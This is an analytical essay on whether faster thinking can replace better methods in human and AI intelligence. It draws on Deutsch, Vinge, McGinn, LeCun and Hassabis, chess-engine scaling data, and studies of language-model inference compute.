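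A commenter on Häggström's post replied that Deutsch never argued that universal explainers can't lose a war, and that the book had left out what he says about speed and memory. Deutsch does allow for differences in both, and these can decide wars and chess games. Häggström is right that "in every important sense" is an overstatement, but his objection doesn't affect the claim about what people could eventually understand. Some of Deutsch's defenders overstate the claim in the same way. The commenter quotes the writer Elliot Temple, who infers from universality that a general AI "won't dramatically outthink us". This doesn't follow, because two minds that could eventually understand the same things can still be a thousand years apart in what they have worked out so far.

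*The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* (2025) makes a similar objection to Deutsch's view that people differ in what they know and not in intelligence. In theory, all universal computers can run the same programs, but real computers have limited memory and speed, so some are far more capable than others. That is a good reason not to call all people equally intelligent. But it doesn't count against the claim that any general mind could understand anything in principle, because that claim already assumes enough time and memory.

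Another response is that Deutsch isn't talking about computation. In an online discussion of his book, the commenter alanf points out that Deutsch treats being a computer and being a universal explainer as different things, with possible levels in between. On this reading, universal computation only rules out speed and memory as permanent limits on understanding. The commenter asks what other limit there could be and where it would come from. This is a fair question, but failing to answer it wouldn't show that no limit exists.

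On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel asked Deutsch whether a "village idiot" could create the theory of quantum computing if he wanted to. Patel mentioned a survey in which more than a fifth of American adults scored at the lowest level of literacy, where people can't do tasks such as totalling a bank deposit slip. The survey is weak evidence against Deutsch, because about a quarter of the people at that level were immigrants, many of whom may still have been learning English. Not knowing English is a lack of knowledge, which is what Deutsch says people differ in. The correlation between brain latencies and intelligence scores is harder for him to explain, since it is hard to see how knowing more would make someone's brain respond sooner. He could reply that the scores measure how quickly people reach an explanation, not whether they could ever reach it. His view is hard to test because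 no experiment has given anyone unlimited time.

### Vinge's dog

The science-fiction writer and mathematician Vernor Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, distinguished "weak superhumanity", a mind like a human's but much faster, from "strong superhumanity", which would be more than a faster human. To illustrate the difference, he asked whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would gain any human insight from a thousand years of a dog's life.

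Some minds almost certainly could not understand some things, however much time they had. A dog that lived a thousand years in one afternoon might learn a great deal about the smells in its garden, but it wouldn't discover that the planets orbit the sun, and thinking even faster wouldn't help. Speed alone therefore cannot make every mind intelligent.

But the claim that a mind could in principle understand anything applies only to general minds, and a dog doesn't have one. It can't follow a written table of rules, so unlimited paper wouldn't help it. Deutsch thinks minds become universal in a single jump, and Greg Egan also describes a threshold that people have crossed. If they are right, Vinge's dog is below that threshold.

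Speed probably doesn't explain why people are so much more intelligent than dogs. As Jiang noted, the main brain rhythms have about the same frequency in all mammals. People might have more memory or better integration, or they might have a method that dogs lack. This is a problem for the practical claim, because the clearest example we have of one mind being far more intelligent than another doesn't seem to depend on speed.

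People may also be below some further threshold. A dog has no idea that it is missing astronomy, and people might be just as unaware of what they are missing. In the theory of computation, we know where the thresholds are. A machine with a fixed amount of memory can't check whether the brackets match in arbitrarily long texts, because it loses count when too many are open at once. With unlimited paper to write on, the same machine can become universal, and nobody has found a physical machine that can compute anything a universal one can't. Nobody has proved a similar result for explanation, because nobody has defined "explaining" precisely enough.

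Vinge also thought that a mind that stays at the same capacity can't live forever. After a few thousand years, he wrote, it would look more like a repeating tape loop than a person. The few thousand years is a guess, but a mind that stores B bits can be in at most 2^B different states, so if nothing new enters it, it must eventually repeat itself or stop. A mind with unlimited time but a fixed memory therefore couldn't work through every problem. People, unlike dogs, can get around this by writing things down.

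### Are some problems closed to human minds?

In 1989 the philosopher Colin McGinn argued that people may never be able to explain how the brain produces consciousness. He called a mind "cognitively closed" to a property if none of its ways of forming concepts could let it grasp that property. A monkey's mind is closed to electrons in this sense, and more time wouldn't change that.

McGinn supposed that the brain has some natural property that explains consciousness. People can observe their experiences by looking inward and their neurons by studying the brain through their senses, but neither method shows them both. McGinn thought that people form concepts of things they can't observe by extending what they perceive, as when they picture molecules as very small objects. Extending what they perceive of the brain would only give them more concepts of physical things. He concluded that humans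 can't understand the property, though it isn't magical and a different kind of mind might find it obvious.

This replies directly to step 4 of Deutsch's argument. Something can have an explanation even if people can't grasp any explanation of it, so denying that people are universal explainers doesn't require appealing to the supernatural. Deutsch needs a further reason to think that people can explain anything that any other mind can.

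McGinn's case that consciousness is actually beyond human understanding is weaker. People have used mathematics to form many concepts that don't resemble anything they perceive, such as spaces with infinitely many dimensions. The philosopher Daniel Dennett pointed out that monkeys can't understand questions about electrons, whereas people do understand the question of how the brain produces consciousness. But it's possible to understand a question without being able to answer it. For example, people can easily understand what it means for a machine to print a 0, but Turing proved that no machine can always determine whether any given machine will ever print one.

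If McGinn is right that even one problem is beyond human understanding, a person thinking a million times faster would be no closer to understanding it. This is compatible with what Turing proved, because a clerk could simulate a mind that did understand consciousness and write down its explanation word for word without being able to make sense of it.

### Carrying out steps and understanding them

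*CT thesis* gives several conditions for a procedure to be mechanical, including that it "demands no insight or ingenuity" from the person who carries it out. Turing's clerk is universal because the job requires no understanding, so the clerk's ability to do it tells us little about what they can understand.

The philosopher John Searle illustrated the difference in 1980 with his Chinese Room. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room. People pass in questions in Chinese, and he follows a rulebook to put together answers that a native speaker would find natural. Searle used the example to ask whether a computer understands anything. *DIC/ISC/CRIA Seminar in Cognitive Informatics* gives a demanding version of his question, in which a program can talk about any subject for a lifetime without anyone being able to tell it from a person. Searle argued that the program still wouldn't understand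 what it said. Many of his critics think that the man, the rulebook and the paper together do understand Chinese, but both sides agree that the man himself doesn't. He is in the same position as a clerk who simulates a cleverer mind.

Mathematicians, too, sometimes know that a theorem is true without understanding why. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring countries match. Their proof relied on a computer to check well over a thousand cases. With enough time, someone could check every case by hand and still have little idea why four colours are enough. Someone who understood the reason could say which maps come closest to needing a fifth colour, or use the idea to prove something else.

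Besides copying down its answers, a person simulating another mind could ask it to explain itself in smaller pieces, learn each piece until they could treat it as a single item, and then combine the pieces. Students learn physics this way. Turing showed that every calculation divides into steps simple enough for a clerk, but nobody has shown that every explanation divides into pieces that fit in human working memory. With Halford's bar charts, people could use a pencil to detect an interaction they couldn't understand, which is a small reason to doubt that every explanation can be divided this way.

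Finding an explanation is harder than understanding one. *The Mind and the Computing Machine*, notes of a 1949 discussion at the University of Manchester, records that the mathematician Max Newman thought the interesting question was whether a machine could have written Kurt Gödel's original paper on the limits of proof. Demis Hassabis, who now chairs Google DeepMind, has proposed a similar test for AI. According to 程 (2026), in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, a Chinese news article, he would give a system only the scientific knowledge available before 1901. The system would pass if it worked out Albert Einstein's discoveries of 1905, including special relativity, without hints.

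Even with unlimited time, people can discover only the explanations that they would recognise as good. A clerk who wrote out every possible text in order of length would eventually write Einstein's papers. This search is hopeless in practice, and the clerk would also have to recognise the right papers among all the nonsense. The clerk could discard theories that made false predictions, but that would still leave many complicated theories that happened to fit the evidence.

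### Are people bad at chess?

In December 2025, Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, said on a podcast that there is "no such thing as general intelligence". The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* describes the public argument that followed. LeCun thinks human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to us. Demis Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent, but argued that a general system can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He also argued that human brains and today's large AI models are both approximately Turing machines.

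LeCun's favourite example is chess. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he argues that if people had general intelligence, a $30 gadget couldn't beat them at it. He adds that computers also took over filling in logarithm tables, which used to be a career for mathematicians, and that they can now solve integrals, once a science-fiction test of a robot's intelligence. LeCun then took the argument further with Goldfeder, Wyder and other colleagues in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They argue that Magnus Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards, and that writing a program that plays much better isn't particularly difficult. They conclude that evolution made people good at learning the kinds of task that mattered for survival, and poor at most others.

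Hassabis answered that Carlsen has a finite memory and limited time to choose a move, and that it is amazing that people with brains evolved for hunting and gathering invented chess at all. Inventing chess doesn't make anyone good at it, but it shows a kind of generality that chess programs lack. A mind can be generally intelligent without being the best at any single task. Goldfeder and colleagues also mention that people can't echolocate like some animals, but people have invented machines that can.

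LeCun's explanation of why people are bad at chess supports the reduction more than it supports his own case. By his account, people lose to chess computers because they explore the tree of possible moves too slowly and don't have enough memory for it. In principle, a person with enough time and paper could follow a chess program's instructions by hand and play just as well, but in practice this would be hopelessly slow. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions per second, so someone who needed a minute for each position would take about 380 years to do one second of its work.

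Goldfeder and colleagues think that what people could do in principle doesn't matter, because real people have limited time, memory and attention. They suggest that AI researchers give up on generality, aim for systems that learn useful new tasks quickly, and measure those systems by how fast they learn. If speed here means clock time, a person who thought ten times faster would get ten times the score, provided that practice and feedback also came ten times faster. The same person would score no higher on Chollet's measure.

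### Counting functions

In AI Podcast's *Yann LeCun*, LeCun also argues mathematically that people are specialised. The optic nerve from one eye has about a million fibres. If each fibre is either on or off, the brain receives a million bits at a time. Recognising a cat, for example, means answering yes to some of the possible patterns and no to the rest. LeCun asks how many of these yes-or-no functions a brain could compute.

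With two fibres there are four possible patterns: both off, both on, or only one of the two on. A function gives a yes or a no for each pattern, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 functions. In general,

number of functions of n bits = 2^(2^n).

In the interview, LeCun gives the number of possible functions of a million binary fibres as 2^1,000,000, but that is the number of patterns the fibres can carry. The number of functions is 2^(2^1,000,000).

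A brain that stores B bits can be in at most 2^B states, so it can pick out at most 2^B functions. The share of all functions that it can pick out is therefore at most

2^B / 2^(2^n) = 2^(B − 2^n).

Suppose a brain stores 10^16 bits, which is towards the high end of estimates. That number has 17 digits, while 2^1,000,000 has 301,030, so the share is practically zero. The brain already falls short when n is 54, as in a six-by-nine grid of squares that can each be black or white. Doubling the brain's memory would only raise that threshold to 55, and thinking speed doesn't appear in the formula.

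However, the same is true of every other mind. The physicist Seth Lloyd estimated in 2002 that the observable universe could store up to about 10^120 bits. Even a computer that used all of them couldn't compute every function of an input of about 400 bits, the size of a grid of 20 by 20 squares. LeCun's count shows that nothing in the universe is general in the sense of being able to compute every function, but it can't show that people are more specialised than some other mind.

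### Functions that are no use to anyone

Hassabis could also reply that nearly all of these functions have no pattern. A function has a pattern if someone can describe it more briefly than by listing its answer to every input, and there are fewer short descriptions than functions. For n fibres, the full list takes 2^n bits. Fewer than 2^(2^n − k) descriptions are more than k bits shorter than the list, so fewer than one in 2^k of the 2^(2^n) functions has such a description. For a million fibres, the list is 2^1,000,000 bits long, and fewer than one function in a million has a description more than 20 bits shorter.

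No mind can learn a patternless function except by memorising it. Suppose someone has seen the answers for three of the four patterns that two fibres can produce. Of the 16 possible functions, two fit those answers, and they disagree about the fourth pattern. If every function is equally likely, anyone who guesses will be right half the time, however intelligent they are. This is a small case of the "no free lunch" theorems, which LeCun and Goldfeder both cite against general intelligence. Averaged over all possible functions, no learning method does better than any other, so the theorems limit a superintelligence as much as they limit a person.

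LeCun seems to accept most of this. He told Manyika that by any measure of complexity, almost everything is random, except for a tiny number of things that are simple by that measure. Goldfeder and colleagues also limit their goal for AI to useful tasks, to exclude a potentially infinite set of useless ones. But nearly all the functions in LeCun's count are useless in this sense, so it is inconsistent to treat people's inability to handle them as a shortcoming.

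The reply doesn't cover functions that have a pattern people can't see. LeCun also gives an example of this, in which a surgeon cuts a baby's optic nerve and reconnects the fibres in a random but fixed order. Signals from neighbouring points in the world would then arrive at distant parts of the visual cortex, where most connections are local. LeCun is sure that the child would never learn to see as well as other people. Nobody has tried it, but he is probably right that the cortex depends on neighbouring fibres carrying signals from neighbouring points.

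The scrambled image still has patterns, though. The order of a million fibres takes about 18.5 million bits to write down, roughly the size of a couple of phone photographs. Anyone who could record the signals could work out the order, because fibres from neighbouring points tend to switch on together. In 2007 Nicolas Le Roux, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues showed that a program could use correlations like these to recover the layout of images whose pixels had been shuffled. So even if a person's visual cortex never adapted to the scrambling, the person could still solve the problem by reasoning about it.

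LeCun also suggests that the molecules in a gas may move in some highly structured way that people aren't wired to perceive and just call heat. That may be so, but people aren't wired to perceive radio waves either, and James Clerk Maxwell predicted those from his equations more than twenty years before Heinrich Hertz detected them. To refute the in-principle claim, someone would need a pattern that another mind could find and use but that people couldn't, even with instruments, computers and unlimited time. McGinn thinks the link between brain and consciousness is such a pattern. Nobody has a confirmed example, which we'd expect if there are none, but also if people can't recognise them.

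## When can more thinking time replace a better method?

A person who could eventually solve every problem might still need longer than the sun will last. The practical claim allows only realistic gains, so whether it holds for speed depends on N, the number of steps in T = N / r. If a better method cuts N by a factor of a billion, a person without that method can't make up the difference by thinking a million times faster.

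### Searching and sorting

Suppose someone packing for an expedition wants the best combination of items from a list of 30. Each item is a yes-or-no choice, so there are 2^30 combinations, or about a billion. Checking one per second would take 34 years, and a million-fold speed-up would cut that to 18 minutes. But every extra item doubles the number of combinations, so 20 more items would cancel the speed-up. With 50 items, the faster packer would need 36 years.

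A chess player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position, and 35^4 is about 1.5 million. A million-fold speed-up therefore lets an exhaustive search look only about four moves further ahead, counting each player's move separately.

Alpha-beta search can save a chess program more work than a million-fold speed-up would. It abandons a line of play as soon as it finds a reply that makes the line worse than a move it has already examined. If each position has 35 legal moves, an exhaustive search ten half-moves deep examines 35^10 final positions, or nearly three quadrillion. At best, alpha-beta search finds an equally good move after examining about 100 million.

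Sorting shows how the size of the problem matters. A simple way to sort a pile of numbered cards is to look through the whole pile for the lowest card, set it aside and start again, which takes roughly n² steps for n cards. Merge sort instead combines single cards into sorted pairs, pairs into sorted fours, and so on. Each round takes about n steps and there are log₂ n rounds. For a billion cards, the totals are

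n² = 10^18 and n log₂ n ≈ 3 × 10^10.

With a million-fold speed-up, sorting a billion cards by the simple method takes as long as 10^12 steps did before. Someone using merge sort at the original speed would still finish about 33 times sooner. For fewer than about 25 million cards, though, the fast person with the simple method finishes first, and could sort a thousand cards in the time the other person takes for a single step.

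### Are real problems as hard as the worst case?

Some writers conclude from calculations like these that even a very fast AI could achieve little more than people do. Ramez Naam, for example, argued that most real-world problems get much harder as they grow, and pointed out that computational chemistry is still difficult even though computing power per dollar has risen trillions of times.

Gwern replies in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that proofs of difficulty usually concern the worst case and an exactly optimal answer, and people seldom need to deal with either. One hard problem is to find the shortest route that visits every city on a list. No known method can do this quickly for every possible list, but programs have found the shortest route through 85,900 cities and a route within 0.05% of the shortest through 1.9 million. People can also often change the problem, for example by putting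 barcodes on a warehouse floor for a robot that is bad at finding its way.

This is a good answer to Naam, but it gives little support to the claim that general intelligence reduces to faster and more integrated thinking, because accepting an approximate answer, exploiting typical cases and putting barcodes on the floor are all changes of method. Gwern also mentions using faster hardware and more of it, which are closer to a speed-up.

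Gwern's point about small advantages is better support for the practical claim. Magnus Carlsen's highest chess rating was 2882, and in 2016 the program Komodo was rated about 3358. Given that difference, Komodo would be expected to win about 94% of games, ignoring draws, and 99.8% of five-game matches. Looking only four half-moves further ahead after a million-fold speed-up could still be enough to win nearly every match.

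The AI researcher John Wentworth argues that people can't owe their success to brute trial and error. The number of possible plans grows exponentially with the number of choices in them, yet people often find a good plan after a few attempts. A lock with 20 dials of ten digits each, for example, has 10^20 combinations. About 100 billion people have ever lived, for very roughly a billion seconds each. If all of them had tried one combination per second for their whole lives, together they would have made about enough tries to open one such lock. But if each dial clicks at the right digit, one person can open it in at most 200 tries.

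Wentworth suggests that people often start with an easier version of a problem. For example, someone planning a trip might choose the flights first and work out how to get to the airport later. If this is right, a faster mind that tried plans at random would do much worse than an ordinary person.

### What speed is worth in chess

Chess lets us measure how much extra thinking time makes up for a worse method, because programs from different decades can play each other with any time limits. The difference between two players' ratings predicts the result. A player rated 100 points higher should score about 64%, and one rated 400 points higher about 91%.

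Ken Thompson, who helped build the chess machine Belle, recalled that in the early 1980s each doubling of speed added about 100 points. The gain shrinks as programs examine more positions. In one test, the program Houdini 3 played against a copy of itself that could examine half as many positions per move:

| Positions per move | Points gained |
|---|---|
| 4,000 against 2,000 | 303 |
| 32,000 against 16,000 | 208 |
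| 256,000 against 128,000 | 136 |
| 2 million against 1 million | 93 |
| 4 million against 2 million | 79 |

In a computer chess forum post, *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo*, Blass estimates that top programs now gain almost nothing from doubling their thinking time. This is partly because two players who hardly ever make a mistake will draw most of their games, however long they think. Further doublings might still help in tasks with more room for improvement.

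In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, hippke (2021) ran Rebel 6, a 1990s chess program, on a modern processor to separate the effect of hardware from that of method. Rebel was rated 2415 on a 1994 home computer, and Stockfish 13 was rated 3630 on a 2020 computer, a gap of 1,215 points. The modern processor let Rebel examine about 200 times as many positions per move. Rebel then played 1,911 games against Stockfish on equal hardware, drawing 18 and losing the rest. From these games, hippke calculated that the newer hardware had added 274 points to Rebel's rating, or 23% of the gap.

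A 200-fold speed-up is about 7.6 doublings, so Rebel gained about 36 points per doubling. At that rate, it would need another 26 doublings, or a further speed-up of about 70 million times, to catch up with Stockfish. Even that would probably not be enough, because the gain per doubling usually falls.

The opposite experiment is to run a new program on old hardware. Stockfish 8, from 2016, has a rating of about 3400 on a modern computer and would have about 3000 on a home computer from 1997. Kasparov was rated around 2800 when he lost to Deep Blue that year. Ratings of people and programs aren't strictly comparable, but it seems that a home computer could have beaten him in 1997 if anyone had known how to write the program.

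Extra speed makes up for more of an older method's disadvantage over shorter periods. According to hippke, Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed 32 times as much computation to match Stockfish 13, from 2021. Good home computers became about eight times faster over those years, which was enough to close half of the 379-point rating gap between the two programs. Method accounts for a larger share of the improvement over longer periods because each further doubling of speed adds less.

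These figures probably understate what speed contributed, because fast computers also helped people find the better methods. Stockfish's developers test proposed changes by having the program play thousands of games against itself, which would have taken far too long on 1994 computers.

The match between Deep Blue and Kasparov gives another measure of how much speed it takes to replace a better method. IBM estimated that Kasparov examined about three positions per second, against Deep Blue's 200 million. Deep Blue won by 3½ to 2½, so speed did make up for Kasparov's better judgement of which positions to examine, but his judgement was worth nearly as much as a 70-million-fold advantage in speed.

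It's less clear how much people gain from doubling their own thinking time. In 2003 Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst found that grandmasters made more and larger mistakes in rapid games than in slow ones, so extra time helps them. But Bruce Burns reported in 2004 that players' results in blitz chess, with less than 5% of the normal time, accounted for up to 81% of the variation in their ratings. The best players in slow games are mostly also the best in blitz, which suggests that much of their advantage comes from recognising good moves quickly rather than from long calculation.

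### Giving AI systems more time

AI developers can train a system for longer or let it think for longer. In 2021 Andy Jones measured this trade-off in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Each tenfold increase in training let a program reach the same strength with about one-fifteenth as much search during play.

Language models seem to need more extra thinking to make up for less training. According to MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, cutting training by a factor of ten means using about 25 times as much computation to answer. But MIRI found that performance levelled off past a certain number of tokens in every period it studied. If the rate held indefinitely, a million-fold increase in thinking would replace about 20,000 times as much training.

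Letting a model write more tokens before it answers is much like speeding it up, because it takes more steps but its training stays the same. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares how six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 performed with each test's usual token limit and with a higher one. The last column below shows the average gain divided by the number of doublings between the two limits.

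| Test | Usual limit | Higher limit | Gain (points) | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 3.5 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 1.9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 0.3 |
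| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.03 |

Doubling the thinking time helped about a hundred times more in mathematics than in medical conversations. The FrontierMath figure is rough because it comes from only twelve problems. The models could also submit many answers and got credit if any was right, so some of the gains came from extra guesses.

On most of these tests, the models stopped producing new answers before they used up their tokens. McFadyen and colleagues ended an attempt when the model submitted essentially the same answer three times in a row. Even when the models learned after each submission that they were wrong, 99% of failed attempts on SWE-Bench Pro and 86% on FrontierMath ended this way. Running the models faster would only have ended these attempts sooner.

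Better models also made better use of the time. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while most of the newer ones were still improving at higher limits. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, Tillman (2026) suggests this is because some models from the past year keep improving far beyond the lengths they trained on, which early reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 did not. An early model that had never written more than 100,000 tokens on a task during training, for example, would have gained nothing from writing a million. If Tillman is right, a mind has to learn to use long thinking times well.

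Other results are more favorable to the practical claim. *GIM* (2026) tested models on tasks that combine several mental abilities, at different settings for how long they think. Raising Claude 4.6 Opus's setting from low to high improved its performance by 0.92 on a logarithmic scale, enough to turn a 50% chance of answering a question correctly into about 71%. The gains for several models were comparable to the difference between two frontier models, so extra time replaced a better model in those cases. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models on simulated attacks on computer networks. Each doubling of computation improved their performance by about the same amount, and the gains had not levelled off at the highest amount tested.

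### When more thinking does harm

A model can also reach a correct answer and then abandon it as it keeps reasoning. In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) interrupted models after every line of reasoning about questions with images and made them answer immediately. If each model had stopped the first time it had the right answer, its accuracy would have been nearly 10% higher on average, and up to 21% higher. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) also links longer reasoning to models abandoning correct answers.

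No one could get all of that improvement in practice, because stopping at the right moment requires knowing the answer. A model that wavers between two options will also be right at some point by luck. But Caldarella and colleagues found that models lost a correct answer more often on open-ended questions (24%) than on multiple-choice ones (11%), where luck should matter most. The mistakes were mostly faulty logic or misreadings of the image, and seldom faulty arithmetic.

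Longer reasoning doesn't lower accuracy on every kind of task. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) found that models stayed accurate on standard arithmetic tests however long they reasoned. Their accuracy fell with longer reasoning on tasks designed to produce this effect, such as simple counting questions with distracting details.

Long problems also give a model more chances to go wrong. *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (Eliassi-Rad, 2026) found that a model's chance of solving a problem falls roughly exponentially with the problem's size. If a model solves 80% of puzzles of one size, we should expect it to solve about 64% of those twice as large and 33% of those five times as large. Larger models could solve larger problems, but they didn't use fewer tokens. A faster model would still make the same mistakes, but it could use the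 time it saved to check its work.

### Many copies or one fast mind?

A company that can't make an AI think a thousand times faster may still be able to run a thousand copies. The copies take as many steps per second in total as the fast mind would, but they can share the work only if one step doesn't have to wait for another. If a fraction s of the steps must happen in order, k copies finish a task at most

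1 / (s + (1 − s) / k)

times sooner. With s at a tenth, a thousand copies finish 9.9 times sooner, and no number of copies could finish more than ten times sooner. A single mind running a thousand times faster would finish a thousand times sooner.

*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with sudoku. In an easy puzzle, several people could fill in different squares at the same time. In a hard one, each square depends on others, so the extra people have to wait. Liu and colleagues argue that much of mathematics, planning and physical simulation resembles the hard puzzle. Their argument relies on a widely believed but unproven assumption about computation. It also covers these problems only in general, so many particular cases may have shortcuts or good approximations.

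*Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) analyses a problem roughly like this one. Two separate railway lines have 100 stops each, and the station names give no clue to their order. A traveller at the end of one line wants to know which of two other end stations is on the same line. They can look up any station to see which stations are next to it. With 99 lookups, they can follow the line to its end and be certain. With 49, they can do no better than chance. A million travellers who make 49 lookups each and vote without sharing what they found also do no better than chance. If they pass their notes from one to the next, they can find the answer, but they take as long as one traveller would.

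The proof simplifies a model's reasoning to a series of such lookups. But when Mirtaheri and colleagues tested real language models on similar problems, one long chain of reasoning again did much better than many short ones. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that, on tasks with many steps, taking a majority vote among a model's short answers helped only slightly, while using the same number of tokens to reason step by step helped a great deal.

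On some tasks, several independent attempts work better than one longer attempt. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) gave small models 16,000 tokens for each mathematics problem. Splitting the tokens among independent attempts led to about 22% higher accuracy than repeatedly telling the model to keep thinking. *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models* (2025) also found that independent attempts were more likely to include a correct answer than repeated revisions of the same length.

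A fresh attempt helps because it doesn't carry over mistakes from the last one. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, ten independent attempts have a 65% chance of at least one success. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones that together used the same number of tokens. On Humanity's Last Exam, the success rate rose from 42% to 61%, but on FrontierMath it rose only from 63% to 65%, and three of the newer models did worse with ten. The ten attempts counted as a success if any of the answers was right, so in practice someone would still have to pick out the right one.

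A single fast mind can also make fresh attempts by starting over. If it has enough memory to hold every copy's notes, a mind that runs k times faster can do whatever k copies can do by taking their shares of the work in turn. The copies can't always do what the fast mind does, so a k-fold speed-up is at least as useful as k copies, and often much more useful.

### When extra time is enough

Extra time works best when a mind already has a method that can complete the task. AISI found that the computation an AI agent needs for cybersecurity and software engineering tasks is proportional to the time a skilled person would take. This was true even for the successful attempt at each task that used the least computation. If an agent can do both a one-hour job and a ten-hour job, it needs about ten times as many steps for the longer one, so a tenfold speed-up would let it finish the longer job in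 about the time the shorter one took before.

Stretching a model beyond the tasks it can normally do takes more computation. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, a forum post, gives an example in which doubling the length of task a model can complete takes eight times as much computation. At that rate, a million-fold speed-up would take a model from one-hour tasks to 100-hour tasks. The eightfold figure is only an illustration, but even this poor return would be valuable to anyone with a 100-hour task.

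According to the post, extra computation should help most where answers are easy to check, as with computer-checked proofs, because a mind that can recognise a right answer can generate many answers and discard the wrong ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting models submit further answers raised their success rate by 9 points when they weren't told whether each answer was right, and by 25 points when they were.

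A fast mind also needs reliable notes, like the person doing long multiplication, and a way to find errors before it builds on them.

A mind that lacks a good method may be able to use extra thinking time to invent one. Suppose someone who thinks a million times faster than other people has to sort a billion cards at one comparison per subjective second, and knows only the simple method. The sorting would take about 32,000 years by everyone else's clock. If they first spent a subjective year, or 32 seconds of everyone else's time, inventing merge sort, the sorting would take a little over eight hours.

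A fast thinker couldn't invent a better sorting method by trying procedures at random, because a million-fold speed-up would only let them search descriptions about 20 bits longer, which is less than three letters of ordinary text. They would have to notice something useful, such as that it's easy to combine two piles that are already in order. Sorting also suits a fast thinker because they can test a new method on ten cards, whereas many other ideas need slow experiments.

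A 200-fold speed-up left 77% of the gap between Rebel and Stockfish in place, which on its own counts against the practical claim. But the main reason to be careful about applying the chess results to people is that Rebel can't change its method, however long it runs. Its author, Ed Schröder, could have used the extra time to write a better program.

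## What would a human mind do if it ran a million times faster?

If Schröder had thought a million times faster than everyone else, a year of work on a better chess program would have taken him 32 seconds. At a thousand times normal speed, it would have taken about a working day.

| | 1,000 times faster | 1,000,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| A year of thought takes | 8.8 hours | 32 seconds |
| A 40-year career takes | 15 days | 21 minutes |
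| One second of outside time feels like | 17 minutes | 12 days |
| A light-speed round trip to the far side of the Earth feels like | 2.2 minutes | 37 hours |

The last row assumes that a signal travels 40,000 kilometres along the Earth's surface, which takes 0.13 seconds at the speed of light.

Andrew Wiles spent about seven years on his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, a problem about whole numbers that had been open for over 350 years. A million-fold speed-up would have cut this to less than four minutes. But nobody knows how a human mind would cope after the first hour or so at that speed. It would go through 122 years in 64 minutes, and Jeanne Calment, the longest-lived person on record, died at 122.

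### Clock speed and thinking speed

Speedup figures like a million usually come from comparing the hardware of brains and computers. Bostrom noted that neurons fire at most about 200 times per second, while a microprocessor runs at about 2 billion cycles per second, which is ten million times as fast. Axons, the fibres that connect neurons, carry signals at up to 120 metres per second, while light travels at 300 million metres per second, about 2.5 million times as fast.

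We can't tell from these ratios how fast a digital mind would think, because one tick of a chip's clock isn't one mental step. In 1982 the computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard noted that a neuron needs a few milliseconds to respond, yet people can recognise a face or understand a word in a few hundred milliseconds. The brain therefore has time for at most about a hundred steps in a row, a limit known as Feldman's 100-step rule. To do so much in so few steps, it must use huge numbers of neurons at once.

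A chip that performed one operation per tick would be hopeless at this. If a second of human thought takes 10^15 operations, the rough estimate used earlier for the clerk, the chip would need

10^15 / (2 × 10^9) = 500,000 seconds,

or nearly six days. So a chip that ticks ten million times faster than a neuron could run a human mind half a million times slower than a brain does. Engineers can make up the difference by adding hardware that works in parallel. To gain the full factor of ten million, they would have to fit each of the brain's hundred steps into a single tick, and nobody knows how to do that.

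Current language models are much slower than the hardware ratios suggest. In September 2026, OpenAI put about 10,000 AI agents to work on a mathematical problem. The company's totals, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, imply that each agent wrote about 41 tokens per second if all of them ran throughout. At three-quarters of a word per token, that is about 12 times as fast as someone speaking at 160 words a minute. In 2024, the company Cerebras used special chips to run a smaller model at about 2,100 tokens per second, or nearly 600 times the speed of speech. Speech is only a rough stand-in for thought, but correcting for that would have to multiply even the Cerebras figure by about 1,700 to reach a million.

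### Burn-out and explosions

Vinge's example of "weak superhumanity" was a mind sped up a million times. He thought it would probably burn out within a few weeks of outside time. He didn't explain why, but three weeks would be about 57,000 years for the mind. He also said that a mind of fixed capacity would resemble a tape loop after a few thousand years, which suggests that the sped-up mind would last only about a day, since it would live through 3,000 years in 26 hours.

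Vinge still expected faster thinking to matter a great deal. Animals adapt to new problems, but often only as fast as natural selection allows. People can ask "what if?" and try things out in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. He expected machines that ran such trials much faster still to bring an equally radical change. But his comparison is a better argument for method than for speed, because people overtook natural selection by using a different method, one that let them test a plan without dying if it failed.

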